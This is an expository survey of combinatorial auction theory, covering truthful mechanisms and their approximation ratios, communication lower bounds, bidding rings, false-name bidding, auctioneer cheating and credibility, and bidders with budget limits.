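Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, relax the condition. They choose the prices at random and require each item to sell about half the time, averaged over those prices. They find such prices by simulating sales with past values. For a given set of simulated buyers, if the other prices stay fixed, an item sells below some cut-off price and not above it, so one simulation shows whether the item would have sold at each possible price. The method runs in polynomial time and can get as close to a ratio of 2 as the seller likes. The number of past values it needs from each buyer's distribution grows as log log m, where m is the number of items, times a constant that depends on the accuracy. For a million items, log log m is about 4.

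They also drop the assumption that the seller knows anything about the buyers. The mechanism puts XOS buyers in random order and randomly chooses between pricing items separately and pricing them all as one lot. It achieves a ratio of order log log m for any set of values, while the best earlier ratio, from 2021, was of order (log log m)². It is truthful in a stronger sense than Lavi and Swamy's mechanism, because honesty remains best even for a buyer who knows how the random choices came out.

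### The best known ratios

The table gives the best known ratios for procedures whose communication grows at most polynomially with the number of items. Ratios that involve m omit constant factors. A valuation is submodular if an extra item adds less to a larger bundle. Each class in the table includes the ones below it.

| Valuations | Ignoring incentives | Deterministic and truthful | Randomised and truthful |
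|---|---|---|---|
| General | √m | m/log m | √m |
| Subadditive | 2 | √(m/log m) | Grows more slowly than log m |
| XOS | 1.58 | √(m/log m) | log log m |
| Submodular | Between 1.23 and 1.58 | √(m/log m) | log log m |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 if ex post, √(m/log m) if dominant-strategy | 1 if ex post, log log m if dominant-strategy |

Truthful rules that randomise lose little compared with ordinary algorithms, which assume that bidders are honest. The known deterministic truthful rules do far worse, but it is not clear that they have to. For ex post truthful rules, researchers have proved only small gaps between what truthful rules and ordinary algorithms can do. Qiu and colleagues discuss one such gap, for auctions with at least three bidders that mix subadditive and single-minded valuations. No deterministic truthful rule with manageable communication can achieve a ratio better than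 1 + √3, or about 2.73, while ordinary algorithms reach 2. But Qiu and colleagues also found that with many bidders ordinary algorithms can't do better than 3, so the gap disappears.

In *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022) proved that for general valuations, no deterministic dominant-strategy truthful rule with polynomial communication has an approximation ratio that grows more slowly than m¹⁻ᵋ, however small the positive number ε. Randomised rules achieve a ratio of √m, so randomisation helps here.

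Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, showed that if a deterministic dominant-strategy rule uses at most 2^γ bits of communication, where γ is between log m and m, its approximation ratio for general valuations is at least of order m/γ. Qiu and Weinberg's list already achieves this ratio, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor. Squaring the communication doubles γ, which only halves the ratio. Keeping the ratio constant as the auction grows requires γ to be proportional to m, and therefore communication exponential in m.

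The same paper shows that the ratio must also grow for bidders with simpler valuations, at least as fast as (m/γ)^(1/5) for XOS valuations and (m/γ)^(1/7) for gross substitutes. The last result is surprising because, under gross substitutes, VCG finds the exact optimum and the right payments with little communication.

### Why a conversation weakens the guarantee

VCG is a dominant-strategy mechanism if all bidders submit complete lists of values at once. Under gross substitutes, the auctioneer can avoid most of that communication by asking questions in rounds, but bidders can then react to one another's answers, so the mechanism is only ex post truthful, as with clinching.

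Dobzinski and colleagues illustrate this with a second-price auction in which bidders announce their bids in turn. Suppose the second bidder plans to bid 9 if the first bids exactly 10, and 0 otherwise. A first bidder who values the item at 10 gains 1 by bidding honestly and 10 by bidding 11.

The same thing can happen in a VCG auction that collects only the information it needs. Suppose Alice and Bob bid for four identical units. In the first round, each publicly states the value of a second and a third unit. Alice says 10 and 5, and Bob says 9 and 1. Each values a second unit more than the other values a third, so each should get two. In the second round, each states how much they would have valued the other's two units, which sets the other's VCG payment. Alice's first answers are consistent with any total from 5 to 10 for Bob's two units.

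Suppose Alice plans to answer 10 in the second round if Bob's first number is 9, and 6 if it is 8. Bob, who values two units at 18, gains 8 by telling the truth. If he claims 8 for the second unit, he still wins two units but gains 12, so honesty is not a dominant strategy for him. Alice loses nothing by this plan, since her second answer affects only Bob's payment.

To prevent this, the auctioneer must make Alice commit to Bob's price before she hears from him. But at that point nobody knows how many units Bob will win, so Alice has to state her value for every possible number. With m identical units, she has to report on the order of m numbers, when a binary search would have found the optimum with a few questions. With m different items, she has to report values for exponentially many bundles. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no dominant-strategy rule that always finds the exact optimum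 can avoid this much reporting, even with two bidders.

For identical units, Dobzinski and colleagues give a dominant-strategy rule that needs little communication and comes as close to the optimal welfare as the auctioneer likes. They left open whether such a rule exists for different items under gross substitutes, and Qiu shows that none does, at least among deterministic rules.

Qiu's proof uses auctions that are hard to solve in one round. The bidders are divided into groups, and each bidder places a high value on some of an enormous number of possible bundles. In each group, one bundle matters because it doesn't compete with the other groups' bundles, and only one bidder in the group values it highly. The auctioneer knows which bundle it is, but the bidders don't. With two rounds, the auctioneer could name the bundle and ask who wants it. With one round, the bidders would have to describe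 their values for all the bundles in advance, which wouldn't fit in a short message.

Qiu then shows that a good dominant-strategy rule would solve these auctions in one round. Honesty cannot be dominant if a bidder's honest first message leads to a good result only when the others cooperate afterwards, because they could plan to cooperate after a dishonest message and do the bidder as much harm as they can after the honest one. The honest message must therefore guarantee a good result whatever the others do next. The auctioneer could then tell from the first messages which bidders are sure of a good result, give them their bundles and stop.

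Proving that a bidder gains a lot is harder than proving that they gain something. In the earlier proof by Dobzinski and colleagues, a bundle was worth everything or nothing, so a bidder who was sure of any gain was sure of the full value. Bidders with gross substitutes valuations can gain a little from part of a bundle. Qiu observes that a short first message can't rule out that the bidder values the important bundle twice as much as they really do. A bidder with the doubled value could imitate the real bidder, pay no more than the real value and keep at least half of the doubled value as profit. A truthful mechanism must give that bidder at least as much for bidding honestly, and the threat from the other bidders then turns this into a large guaranteed gain.

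Because the constants in the proof are loose, this result applies under gross substitutes only when m/γ is at least 800⁷, or about 2 × 10²⁰, so it rules out nothing for a sale of a few hundred licences. It also doesn't cover randomised rules, which achieve a ratio of log log m with many bidders. With two bidders, however, Qiu shows that even randomised dominant-strategy rules need exponential communication to guarantee 99.99% of the optimum under gross substitutes. The same paper gives a randomised rule for two submodular bidders with a ratio of about 1.62, the first to do better than 2. The rule gives away some of the items at random and sells the rest at second prices.

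Whether an auctioneer should worry about the difference between ex post and dominant-strategy truthfulness depends on the bidders. If Bob thinks Alice cares only about her own payoff, he has little reason to expect her to follow her plan, because she gains nothing from it. He has more reason to expect it if they are competing companies and she would like him to overpay. Keeping bidders' answers private would stop Alice from reacting to them directly, but later questions can still reveal what others said. Dobzinski and colleagues knew of only one setting in which private messages helped.

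### Whether the sacrifice is worth making

Rothkopf argued that research that keeps honest bidding dominant by compromising on other practical matters is "of limited practical value". For deterministic rules in auctions with complements, later evidence mostly supports him. With 1,000 items, such a rule would achieve only about a hundredth of the optimal welfare in the worst case, whereas commercial solvers can find the exact optimum for the bids that companies actually submit. Even if some of those bids are false, the exact method is likely to lose much less welfare. Lavi and Swamy's lottery is no better suited to a spectrum sale, because a government can't easily explain leaving licences unsold by design.

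Worst-case ratios exaggerate the loss from the greedy rule. Lehmann and colleagues report experiments in which it came much closer to the optimum than the worst-case ratio of √m implies, and in their example it loses only 1 of the optimal value of 19. But truthful approximate rules can also reduce revenue. In the same example, the greedy auction raises 9.50, while VCG would have sold both items to Green for 18.

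Rothkopf's objection is weakest against posted prices. Bidders do not have to value every bundle, and the seller does not have to solve the winner determination problem. Posted prices also suit markets where buyers come and go, in which nobody could run VCG. Losing up to half the welfare is too much for a one-off sale of valuable licences to a few known companies. It is easier to accept for a shop or website, where the seller can learn the prices from earlier customers and an auction would put many customers off.

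Under gross substitutes, an auctioneer can achieve the exact optimum with modest communication by accepting ex post truthfulness instead of dominant-strategy truthfulness, as clinching auctions already do. This is a smaller concession than giving up welfare, and it still leaves bidders with good reason to be honest. This result supports Rothkopf's view that dominant-strategy truthfulness should not be protected above all else.

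## Collusion, false names and cheating by the auctioneer

VCG is designed to make honest bidding each bidder's best strategy. This assumes that each bidder acts alone and under one name, and that the auctioneer calculates the prices from real bids. Bidders can profit by colluding or using false names, and auctioneers can profit by inventing bids.

### Bidding rings

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete. Rothkopf describes two bidders who value an item at 100 and 90. If both bid honestly in a second-price auction, the first wins and pays 90, for a gain of 10. If the first instead promises the second a bribe of 40 for bidding no more than 10, the first bids 100, pays 10 and gains 50 after the bribe. The second gains 40 instead of nothing, and the seller receives 80 less.

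The deal is self-enforcing because the second bidder can't gain by breaking it. If the second bidder bids 90, the first still wins, sees from the price that the second has broken the agreement, and keeps the 40. To win the item, the second would have to pay 100 for something worth 90. In a first-price auction, the first bidder has to bid 10 to pay 10, so the second can bid 11, win, and gain 79. No court would enforce the agreement, because the ring is illegal. Ascending auctions are as vulnerable to collusion as second-price ones, since the intended winner can outbid a partner who breaks the deal.

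A bidding ring whose winner is the member who values the item most lowers the seller's revenue without reducing welfare. With several items, the members may not need bribes to cooperate. In the earlier example with two identical items, the bidders pay 8 and 1 because each reports some value for a second item. If both claim that a second item is worthless to them, each still wins one and pays nothing. Neither gains by breaking this agreement, because a second item would now cost 12 and is worth at most 8 to either bidder.

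### Losing bidders who win together

Under VCG, bidders who would lose if everyone were honest can also profit by lying together. Ausubel and Milgrom show this by lowering the small bidders' values in the two-licence auction. Bidder 1 still values the pair at 2, but bidders 2 and 3 now value a licence at only 0.5 each. If everyone is honest, bidder 1 wins and pays 1. If bidders 2 and 3 both bid 2, each wins a licence and pays nothing, because the other's bid already matches bidder 1's offer. Revenue drops from 1 to zero and welfare from 2 to 1.

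The lie is risky for a bidder whose partner doesn't join in. If bidder 2 bid 2 while bidder 3 honestly bid 0.5, both would win, but bidder 2 would pay 1.5 for a licence worth 0.5. Bidder 3 gains nothing by bidding honestly, though, since it wins and pays nothing either way. Bigger lies are safer. If bidder 1 unexpectedly offered 3 for the pair, the small bidders would pay 1 each if they had both bid 2, but nothing if they had both bid 5.

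Losers can't profit this way when all possible values satisfy gross substitutes, because each loser in the group pays at least what it would have paid by lying alone, which is at least what the items are worth to it. Ausubel and Milgrom also prove a converse, under the same assumptions as their theorem on the core. If a bidder can have values that violate gross substitutes, then in some auctions losing bidders can profit from a joint lie. Gross substitutes doesn't prevent rings that include the winner. For example, the ring with values of 100 and 90 works in a sale of one item, where the condition always holds.

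### One bidder under several names

A single company can pose as both small bidders. If it values each licence at 0.5 and the pair at 1, it can register twice, bid 2 under each name and take both licences for nothing. Yuko Sakurai, Makoto Yokoo and Shigeo Matsubara described such false-name bids in 1999, when the spread of internet auctions meant that a bidder might need only a new e-mail address to create a new identity.

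A bidder who would have won honestly can use false names to pay less. In an example adapted by Rothkopf, one bidder values a set of three items at 3, a rival values it at 2, and neither wants anything less than the full set. Bidding honestly, the first bidder wins and pays 2. If this bidder instead enters under three names, each bidding 1 for a different item, all three names win. If any one of them were absent, the remaining bidders could reach a total value of at most 2, which they already have in the chosen outcome, so each name pays nothing.

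In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) prove that no other efficient rule solves the problem of false-name bidding in general. They call a rule false-name-proof if honest bidding under one name is a dominant strategy and never leaves the bidder worse off than staying out. Their proof compares three auctions of two items, illustrated here with specific numbers. In all three, a rival values the pair at 12 and either item alone at 0.

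- Ann wants only the first item and Bob only the second, and each values it at 7. Efficiency requires them to win, since 14 is more than 12. Ann would still have to win with any value above 5, and could not then pay more than that value. Her price must therefore be at most 5, or she would understate her value. The same holds for Bob.
- Ann values each item at 7 and wants both, and Bob is absent. She must win both. She could enter as herself and as Bob and pay at most 10, so the rule cannot charge her more than 10 under one name.
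- Ann values each item at 5.50, and Bob is again absent. Efficiency gives the pair to the rival, since 11 is less than 12. But Ann can claim to value each item at 7, pay at most 10 and gain at least 1.

An efficient rule therefore fails in at least one of these auctions. VCG fails in the second, where Ann pays 12 if she bids under one name and 10 if she bids under two.

VCG is false-name-proof in narrower settings. Yokoo and colleagues show that this holds under essentially the same condition that keeps the VCG outcome in the core, bidder-submodularity. No bidder therefore gains from using false names when all bidders' values satisfy gross substitutes. The auctioneer must reject reports that break the condition, because one bidder's false report could make false names profitable for another. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives a different test, based on the most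 value that a bidder's rivals could together get from each set of items. False names don't help the bidder if an extra item always adds less to this combined value when the set is larger. It is not enough for each rival's own values to have this property.

### How much protection bidders' ignorance gives

A bidder who doesn't know the rivals' bids may lose money by bidding under several names. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019), in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*, consider a bidder who values a pair of identical items at 1 and bids under two names, offering 0.5 for one item under each. Against a rival who offers 0.8 for the pair, splitting the bid cuts the total payment from 0.8 to 0.6. Against a rival who offers 0.4 for just one item, it raises the payment from 0.4 to 0.8, because each name pays 0.4 for displacing the same rival.

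Gafni and colleagues model bidders who each want either one item or the pair, with all bidders' values drawn from the same distribution. With two bidders, honest bidding under one name is an equilibrium whenever a bidder wants a single item with probability at least 2/3, whatever the distribution of values per item. With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution. Gafni and colleagues found useful thresholds for several common distributions, but the required probability rose with the number of bidders, so extra competition doesn't make false names less of a threat.

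Computational difficulty offers less protection. Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, prove that finding a profitable set of false-name bids is NP-hard, even against one rival whose bids the cheater knows. But this is a worst-case result, and simply splitting a bid into one bid per item takes hardly any computation.

### What false-name-proof rules lose

The simplest false-name-proof rule sells all the items as one lot in a second-price auction. With m items, this can achieve as little as 1/m of the optimal welfare. Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, show that other known rules can achieve none of the optimal welfare in the worst case, and that no rule in a broad class can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of it.

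The argument can be shown with two items. Suppose one bidder offers 10 for both, a second offers 9.90 for the first item, and the rule gives both items to the first bidder. A third bidder then offers 4.90 for the second item. If this bidder could win, someone offering 9.90 for the second item would also win it and pay at most 4.90. A rule that treats the items alike would then charge the second bidder at most 4.90 for the first item too. The second bidder could therefore invent a bidder who offers 9.90 for the second item, and get both items for at most 9.80, when the first item alone is worth 9.90 to them. To prevent this, the rule has to reject the third bidder's offer of 4.90 even when it is honest.

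By the same reasoning, with ten items the rule must accept an offer of 10 for everything over offers of 9.90 for one item and 4.90 for each of the other nine, even though those offers total 54. The theorem covers rules that use no lotteries and treat all items alike. It also assumes that a bidder who wins everything still wins everything when the auctioneer adds an item that nobody else wants. Iwasaki and colleagues constructed a rule that achieves the limit of 2/(m + 1) when each bidder wants only one bundle.

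An auctioneer might do better to keep VCG and tolerate some cheating. In *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014) consider bidders for whom an item never adds more than α times as much value to a larger bundle as to a smaller one. If the bidders reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing only their own bids, VCG achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the optimal welfare. This holds no matter how many of them use false names, provided that their bids also respect the limit α and none of them risks paying more than the items are worth to them.

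When α is 1, VCG therefore keeps at least half the welfare. With ten items, its guarantee is higher than the 2/11 limit on false-name-proof rules whenever α is below 4.5. But such an equilibrium may not exist, and there is no guarantee when complementarities are extreme. In the two-licence auction, a single licence is worth nothing to bidder 1 and the second adds 2, so no finite α applies.

### Buyers and sellers against the operator

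In a two-sided market, a buyer and a seller can conspire to increase the operator's deficit under VCG. In the earlier house sale, the buyer pays 40 and the owner receives 100. If the buyer claims a value of 200 and the owner claims a value of zero, the buyer pays nothing and the owner receives 200. They can then split the money and even return the house to its original owner.

Competing traders limit this fraud, because they narrow the gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. In 2000, Benjamin Hobbs, Rothkopf and two colleagues examined a version of it for electricity markets. A power supplier and a power user connected to the grid at the same point can both overstate their quantities, which increases what the grid operator pays each of them. The extra supply and demand cancel out, so the operator can't detect the fraud from the net flow at that point and has to meter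 each of them separately. With a storable commodity, the conspirators could pass the same goods back and forth, and metering deliveries would not reveal the fraud.

### Invented bids

The auctioneer can also cheat by inventing bids. If the two highest bids in a second-price auction are 15 and 10, a fake bid of 14 raises the price from 10 to 14. Having a trusted third party handle the bids doesn't fully prevent this, because a seller who can roughly guess the top two bids can ask a friend to bid between them.

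An auctioneer can gain much more from invented bids when bidders want bundles. In the original two-licence auction, bidders 2 and 3 each bid 2 and pay nothing. If the auctioneer falsely claims that bidder 1 offered 3.98 for the pair, each small bidder owes 1.98, and the seller collects 3.96. Neither small bidder can detect the lie from their own bid and price.

Stamp dealers have run second-price auctions by mail since the 1890s, and one admitted to this kind of cheating. Jeff Purser, who auctioned stamps in Connecticut in the 1980s, told the economist David Lucking-Reiley that he had promised customers he would reduce each winning bid to one step above the next highest. In one sale he charged an elderly regular customer the full bid on every lot, because a bank loan was due the next day. Purser's wife, who ran the business with him, would go along only if they promised the lower price in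 the next catalogue "unless we need the money". Purser recalculated the invoices and later left the business.

Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, found that experienced collectors expected such behaviour and bid cautiously with dealers they did not trust. He thought online auctions might reduce the problem. At the time, eBay published the losing bids and the bidders' e-mail addresses. It also earned a commission of 5% or less, compared with around 25% for a traditional auctioneer, so it had less to gain from higher prices. But a seller on such a site can still bid on their own goods under another name.

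### Which auctions an auctioneer will run honestly

Akbarpour and Li (2020) ask in *Credible Auctions* which auctions give the auctioneer no reason to cheat. In their model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. A deviation from the rules is safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. In a second-price auction, charging 99 to someone who bid 100 when the second-highest bid was lower is safe, because as far as the winner knows, another bidder might have bid 99. An auction is credible if no safe deviation raises the auctioneer's expected profit.

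"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) proves that in any credible sealed-bid sale of one item, what the winner pays depends only on the winner's own bid. Otherwise, an auctioneer who has seen all the bids could invent rival bids that raise the price, and the winner couldn't tell. A second-price auction isn't credible, because honest bidding is a dominant strategy there only if the rivals' bids set the price and the winner's own bid doesn't.

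This conflict leads to a trilemma. Akbarpour and Li assume that the auctioneer wants revenue, only the winner pays, and bidders' private values are independent draws from the same distribution, which satisfies a standard regularity condition. They consider auctions that maximise expected revenue, which requires the best reserve price. None of these auctions has all three properties in the table, and each standard format has two.

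| Format | Each bidder acts only once | Honesty is dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The first-price auction is the only format with its combination of properties, and under some technical conditions the same is true of the ascending auction. An ascending auction is credible because the auctioneer doesn't know how high the last bidder will go. Suppose two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the best reserve price is 0.5, and one bidder quits at 0.6. The auctioneer can sell at 0.6 or invent a bid that pushes the price to 0.7. The remaining bidder would accept 0.7 with probability 3/4, so inventing the bid gives expected revenue of 0.525, less than the 0.6 from selling immediately.

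An efficient auction has no reserve above the seller's own value, so the ascending format loses this protection against invented bids. If the first bidder quits at 0.2, the auctioneer can invent bids up to 0.5 and earn 0.31 on average instead of 0.2. A revenue-seeking auctioneer therefore has a reason to cheat in an ascending auction meant to reproduce the VCG outcome.

Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that sealed bidding is even less credible when only the seller knows her cost of giving up the item. Even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is then not credible. For example, a seller who already has a bid of 1.67 can tell another bidder that her costs are high and the minimum price is 2. If that bidder accepts with probability 1/2, the seller's expected revenue rises to 1.83. In their model, the ascending auction is still credible,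 and the first-price auction becomes credible again if the seller publicly announces the reserve price.

If all bidders announced their bids publicly and at the same moment, the auctioneer could not invent or misreport any. But openness can help bidding rings. Auction houses say they hide the winner's name partly because this makes it easier for ring members to break their agreements.

### Cryptographic replies

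Cryptography can hold the auctioneer to the real bids without requiring bidders to announce them at the start. In the deferred revelation auction, each bidder first sends a commitment, an encoded bid that nobody else can read and the bidder can't change. The auctioneer must pass all the commitments to every bidder before the bidders reveal their bids, so it can't invent a bid after seeing the real ones.

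The auctioneer could still plant many commitments at different prices and reveal only the one just below the highest real bid. To deter this, every commitment comes with a deposit, which the sender loses if they don't reveal the bid. This works only if the deposits are large compared with what the auctioneer could gain, so the proofs assume that very high values are sufficiently rare, that nobody can break the encoding, and that all bidders see the same list of commitments.

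*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later extensions. Chitra and colleagues showed that any public broadcast channel can replace the blockchain used in earlier work. Ganesh and Zhang extended the auction to sales where the groups of bidders who can win together form a matroid, as they do when several identical items are sold to bidders who each want one. They also proved that the auction is not credible beyond matroids. The groups in the two-licence auction do not form a matroid, because either bidder 1 wins alone or bidders 2 and 3 win together. The method therefore fails in the bundle sales where an invented bid can be most profitable.

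Other protocols find the second-highest bid without disclosing the others, which also protects bidders' privacy. Rothkopf pointed out that bidders who learn they have lost may not bother to complete the remaining steps, so the protocol needs either deposits or a design that leaves losers nothing more to do. In 2007 he knew of no sale that had used cryptography to run a Vickrey auction, and of no practical protocol for VCG in general. The extensions since then are theorems about when such auctions would work and do not report commercial sales.

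None of these methods shows who is behind a bid. A seller's friend can commit to a bid, pay the deposit and reveal the bid like anyone else, and so can a bidder using three names. To stop them, the auctioneer has to verify identities, as governments can when a few known companies bid for licences, but those companies can still form a bidding ring.

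## Budgets, shared information and repeated sales

A bidder who acts alone, uses one name and trusts the auctioneer may still have no dominant strategy under VCG. The proof that truthful bidding is dominant also assumes that bidders can pay any price up to their value, that learning what their rivals know would not change that value, and that later sales do not affect how much they want to win this one.

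### Bidders who cannot pay their full value

Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two identical licences in which bidder A has $1.2 billion to spend. A values one licence at $1 billion and the pair at $2 billion. Bidder B wants one licence and values it at $0.8 billion. Bidder C also wants one, but values it at $1.1 billion or at nothing, depending on whether it can get a substitute elsewhere. In the efficient allocation, A gets both licences if C values a licence at nothing and one if C values it at $1.1 billion. A's VCG payment is $0.8 billion in either case, which A can afford.

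A cannot bid $2 billion for the pair. If it bids its whole $1.2 billion budget for the pair, its best bid for a single licence depends on C.

| A's bid for one licence | Result if C drops out | Result if C bids $1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below $0.4 billion | Wins both, gains $1.2 billion | Wins nothing |
| $0.4–0.8 billion | Wins one, gains $1 billion | Wins nothing |
| Above $0.8 billion | Wins one, gains $1 billion | Wins one, gains $0.2 billion |

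If C drops out, a high bid from A for one licence leads the auctioneer to give A and B one licence each. If C stays in, A needs that high bid to win anything. No bid is best in both cases, so A has no dominant strategy. Letting A bid beyond its budget would be risky, because if C valued a licence at $0.9 billion, A would win both licences by bidding honestly and owe $1.7 billion.

A sale of one item is simpler, because bidding the smaller of one's value and one's budget is a dominant strategy. The item can still go to someone other than the bidder who values it most. Rothkopf advised a company that valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million. A rival who valued it at $70 million would have won, reducing welfare by $15 million. The seller could not have detected the problem from the bids, because the company stopped at $65 million, as a bidder with that value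 would have.

### Clinching with known and unknown budgets

When the person who values an item most cannot pay for it, maximising total value may be impossible. In *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012) therefore use a weaker criterion, Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome within the budgets would make a bidder or the auctioneer better off without making another of them worse off. In their model, the units are identical and each bidder has a constant value per unit. Pareto optimality then means that the auctioneer sells all the units and no winner could profitably resell one to a bidder who values it more and has enough money left.

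If the auctioneer knows the budgets, clinching achieves this. Each bidder demands as many units as its remaining money can buy, until the price reaches its value. One of their examples has three units for sale. Bidders 1 and 2 value a unit at far more than they can pay and have budgets of 1 and 1.9. Bidder 3 has a value and a budget of 1. When the price passes 0.5, bidders 1 and 3 can afford only one unit each, so bidder 2 clinches the third for 0.5. At a price of 1, bidder 3 gains nothing by continuing, so bidders 1 and 2 take one unit each. Bidder 2 pays 1.5 in total for two units. Honesty is a dominant strategy because a bidder can lie only about its value, which amounts to choosing when to quit, and it does best to quit when the price reaches its value.

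Clinching stops being truthful if bidders can also lie about their budgets. Suppose two bidders with very high values compete for two units and have budgets of 1 and 1.4. If both are honest, bidder 1 can afford only one unit once the price passes 0.5. Bidder 2 clinches a unit at that price and has 0.9 left, so bidder 1 gets the other unit for 0.9. If bidder 1 claims a budget of 1.2, it can keep demanding two units until the price reaches 0.6. Bidder 2 then pays 0.6 for the first unit and has only 0.8 left, so bidder 1 gets the second for 0.8.

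No other auction solves this. When both values and budgets are private and there are at least two units and two bidders, no deterministic auction has all of these properties:

- Honesty about value and budget is a dominant strategy.
- Nobody pays more than their budget or more than their units are worth to them.
- The auctioneer does not pay out more than it collects.
- The outcome is always Pareto optimal.

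The proof starts from the case of two bidders with known budgets, where the clinching auction is the only one with these properties, apart from special cases such as ties. An auction with the same properties for private budgets would have to match the clinching auction for practically every pair of budgets, but bidders in the clinching auction can gain by lying about their budgets.

An auctioneer who drops the limit on payouts can avoid the result by paying each bidder the others' total value, as in a Groves payment with hᵢ set to zero, but this could be very expensive. Lotteries are a cheaper alternative. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) gives a randomised auction that is truthful and Pareto optimal with private budgets when the good is infinitely divisible. In that setting, bidders can gain only by overstating their budgets, and a random payment can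 deter them. For example, a bidder who reports a budget of 1.2 and owes 0.8 could instead pay 1.2 with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise, so a bidder who really has only 1 would risk owing more than they could pay.

Another exception arises when all the bidders' values are very high. Each bidder then pays its whole budget and receives a fraction of the good proportional to that budget. A bidder that overstates its budget is charged more than it can pay, and one that understates it loses more value than it saves in money. With budgets of 1 and 3, this works if the bidders value the whole good at at least about 5.3 and 16 respectively.

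Even when the auctioneer knows the budgets, the impossibility remains unless bidders' values are simple. Lavi and May (2012), in *A Note on the Incompatibility of Strategy-proofness and Pareto-optimality*, prove this for identical items that are complements, even with two items and two bidders. Yi (2023), in *A note on the impossibility of multi-unit auctions with budget-constrained bidders*, extends the result to bidders for whom each extra unit is worth less than the last. *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (2010) adapts clinching to different items when each bidder values all the items in some set equally, but the auctioneer must know those sets as well as the budgets.

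*Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) points out that the uniqueness of the clinching auction is also a drawback for designers. Auctioneers rarely care only about Pareto optimality, and if just one auction achieves it, they can't adjust the design for other goals without losing Pareto optimality.

### One item per bidder

When each bidder wants only one item and has no budget limit, a simple ascending auction is truthful and efficient, and always produces an outcome in the core. Batziou, Bichler and Fichtl (2022), in *Core-Stability in Assignment Markets with Financially Constrained Buyers*, show that with budgets, no truthful mechanism always does so, even in this one-item setting.

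The proof uses two items and three bidders who each value either item at 10 and have a budget of 1. Two of them get an item for 1 and the third gets nothing. If the third claims a budget of 2, any core outcome must give that bidder an item, because it appears able to outbid the others. The price must still be 1, since the bidder would switch to the other item if its own cost more. The third bidder therefore gains 9 by lying, and the price is within its true budget.

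Batziou and colleagues also give an ascending auction that always ends in the core if bidders answer honestly. When a price rise would push bidders past their budgets, the auctioneer cancels the rise and bars one of them from the item. The choice of bidder can change the total value, which in one of their examples is 16 if one bidder is barred and 13 if another is. If the auctioneer never has to choose, the auction finds the best core outcome, and the auctioneer can check afterwards whether this condition held. If the auctioneer does have to choose, welfare can be arbitrarily low. Choosing correctly is NP-hard even for an auctioneer who knows all the values and budgets.

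### A buyer with a fixed budget

A buyer's budget can also be smaller than its VCG payment. In the earlier house sale, a public agency with 60 to spend could not have paid the required 100.

Yaron Singer introduced budget-feasible mechanisms for buyers with a limited budget. Sellers have private costs, reporting them honestly is a dominant strategy, and the total payment never exceeds the budget. Most research assumes that each seller has a single item. Under that assumption, mechanisms can guarantee a constant fraction of the best value the buyer could get if it knew the costs, for a wide range of valuations. *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy, 2025) shows that this guarantee no longer holds when a seller has several items.

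Suppose a buyer with a budget of 100 faces one seller with two items, A and B, worth 1 and 1,000 to the buyer. The seller may be able to supply only A, at a cost of 100, so the buyer must offer 100 for A alone to guarantee any fraction of the best achievable value. By the same reasoning, the buyer must offer 100 for B alone, and can't offer more than 100 for both. A seller whose costs are 1 for A and 2 for B therefore prefers to sell only A, and the buyer gets a value of 1 instead of 1,001.

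Neogi and colleagues prove that no deterministic mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value. Randomized mechanisms do only a little better, guaranteeing at most 1/n of the best value, where n is the number of items, even if the payment has to stay within the budget only on average.

They address this by changing the benchmark. The new benchmark is the highest value that any affordable set of items retains after losing the seller who contributes most to it. For buyers with XOS valuations, they construct mechanisms, most of which use VCG as a component, that always achieve at least a constant fraction of this benchmark. If no seller provides more than a tenth of the best value, the benchmark is at least nine tenths of that value. In the example with one seller, the benchmark is zero, so any outcome satisfies the guarantee. A city buying from dozens of contractors could therefore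 use such a mechanism with more confidence than a city that depends on a single supplier.

### How common budgets are

In 2006 Ausubel and Milgrom had no data on how often budgets bind, but they suspected that they often do. Online advertising now offers the clearest evidence. *Budget-Constrained Auctions with Unassured Priors* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that advertisers commonly set long-term budgets and that platforms run systems to keep payments within them. Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan suggest that for advertisers on Google and Yahoo, a budget may be more real than a valuation.

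"Multi-unit Auctions with Budget Limits" calls the meaning of bidders' budgets "somewhat of a mystery", since a company's limit often doesn't reflect how much cash it has. The limit may be a way to control risk or an administrative rule. If a manager can get the limit raised for a good enough bargain, the theorems about hard limits overstate the problem.

### When rivals know something about the value

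A bidder with a budget still knows what the item is worth to it, but an oil company bidding for a drilling tract may not know the tract's value, because that value can depend on information its rivals have. Economists call such values interdependent.

Suppose two companies have each surveyed the part of a tract nearest its own wells, with results s₁ and s₂. The tract is worth s₁ + s₂/2 to company 1 and s₂ + s₁/2 to company 2. If s₁ is 8 and s₂ is 4, the tract is worth 10 to company 1 and 8 to company 2, so company 1 should win.

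An auctioneer who collected the surveys and applied the VCG formula would charge company 1 the tract's value to company 2, which is 8. That value includes half of company 1's own survey, so company 1 could report 5 instead of 8, still win, and pay 6.5. The VCG proof assumes that a bidder's report doesn't change what outcomes are worth to the other bidders, but here it does.

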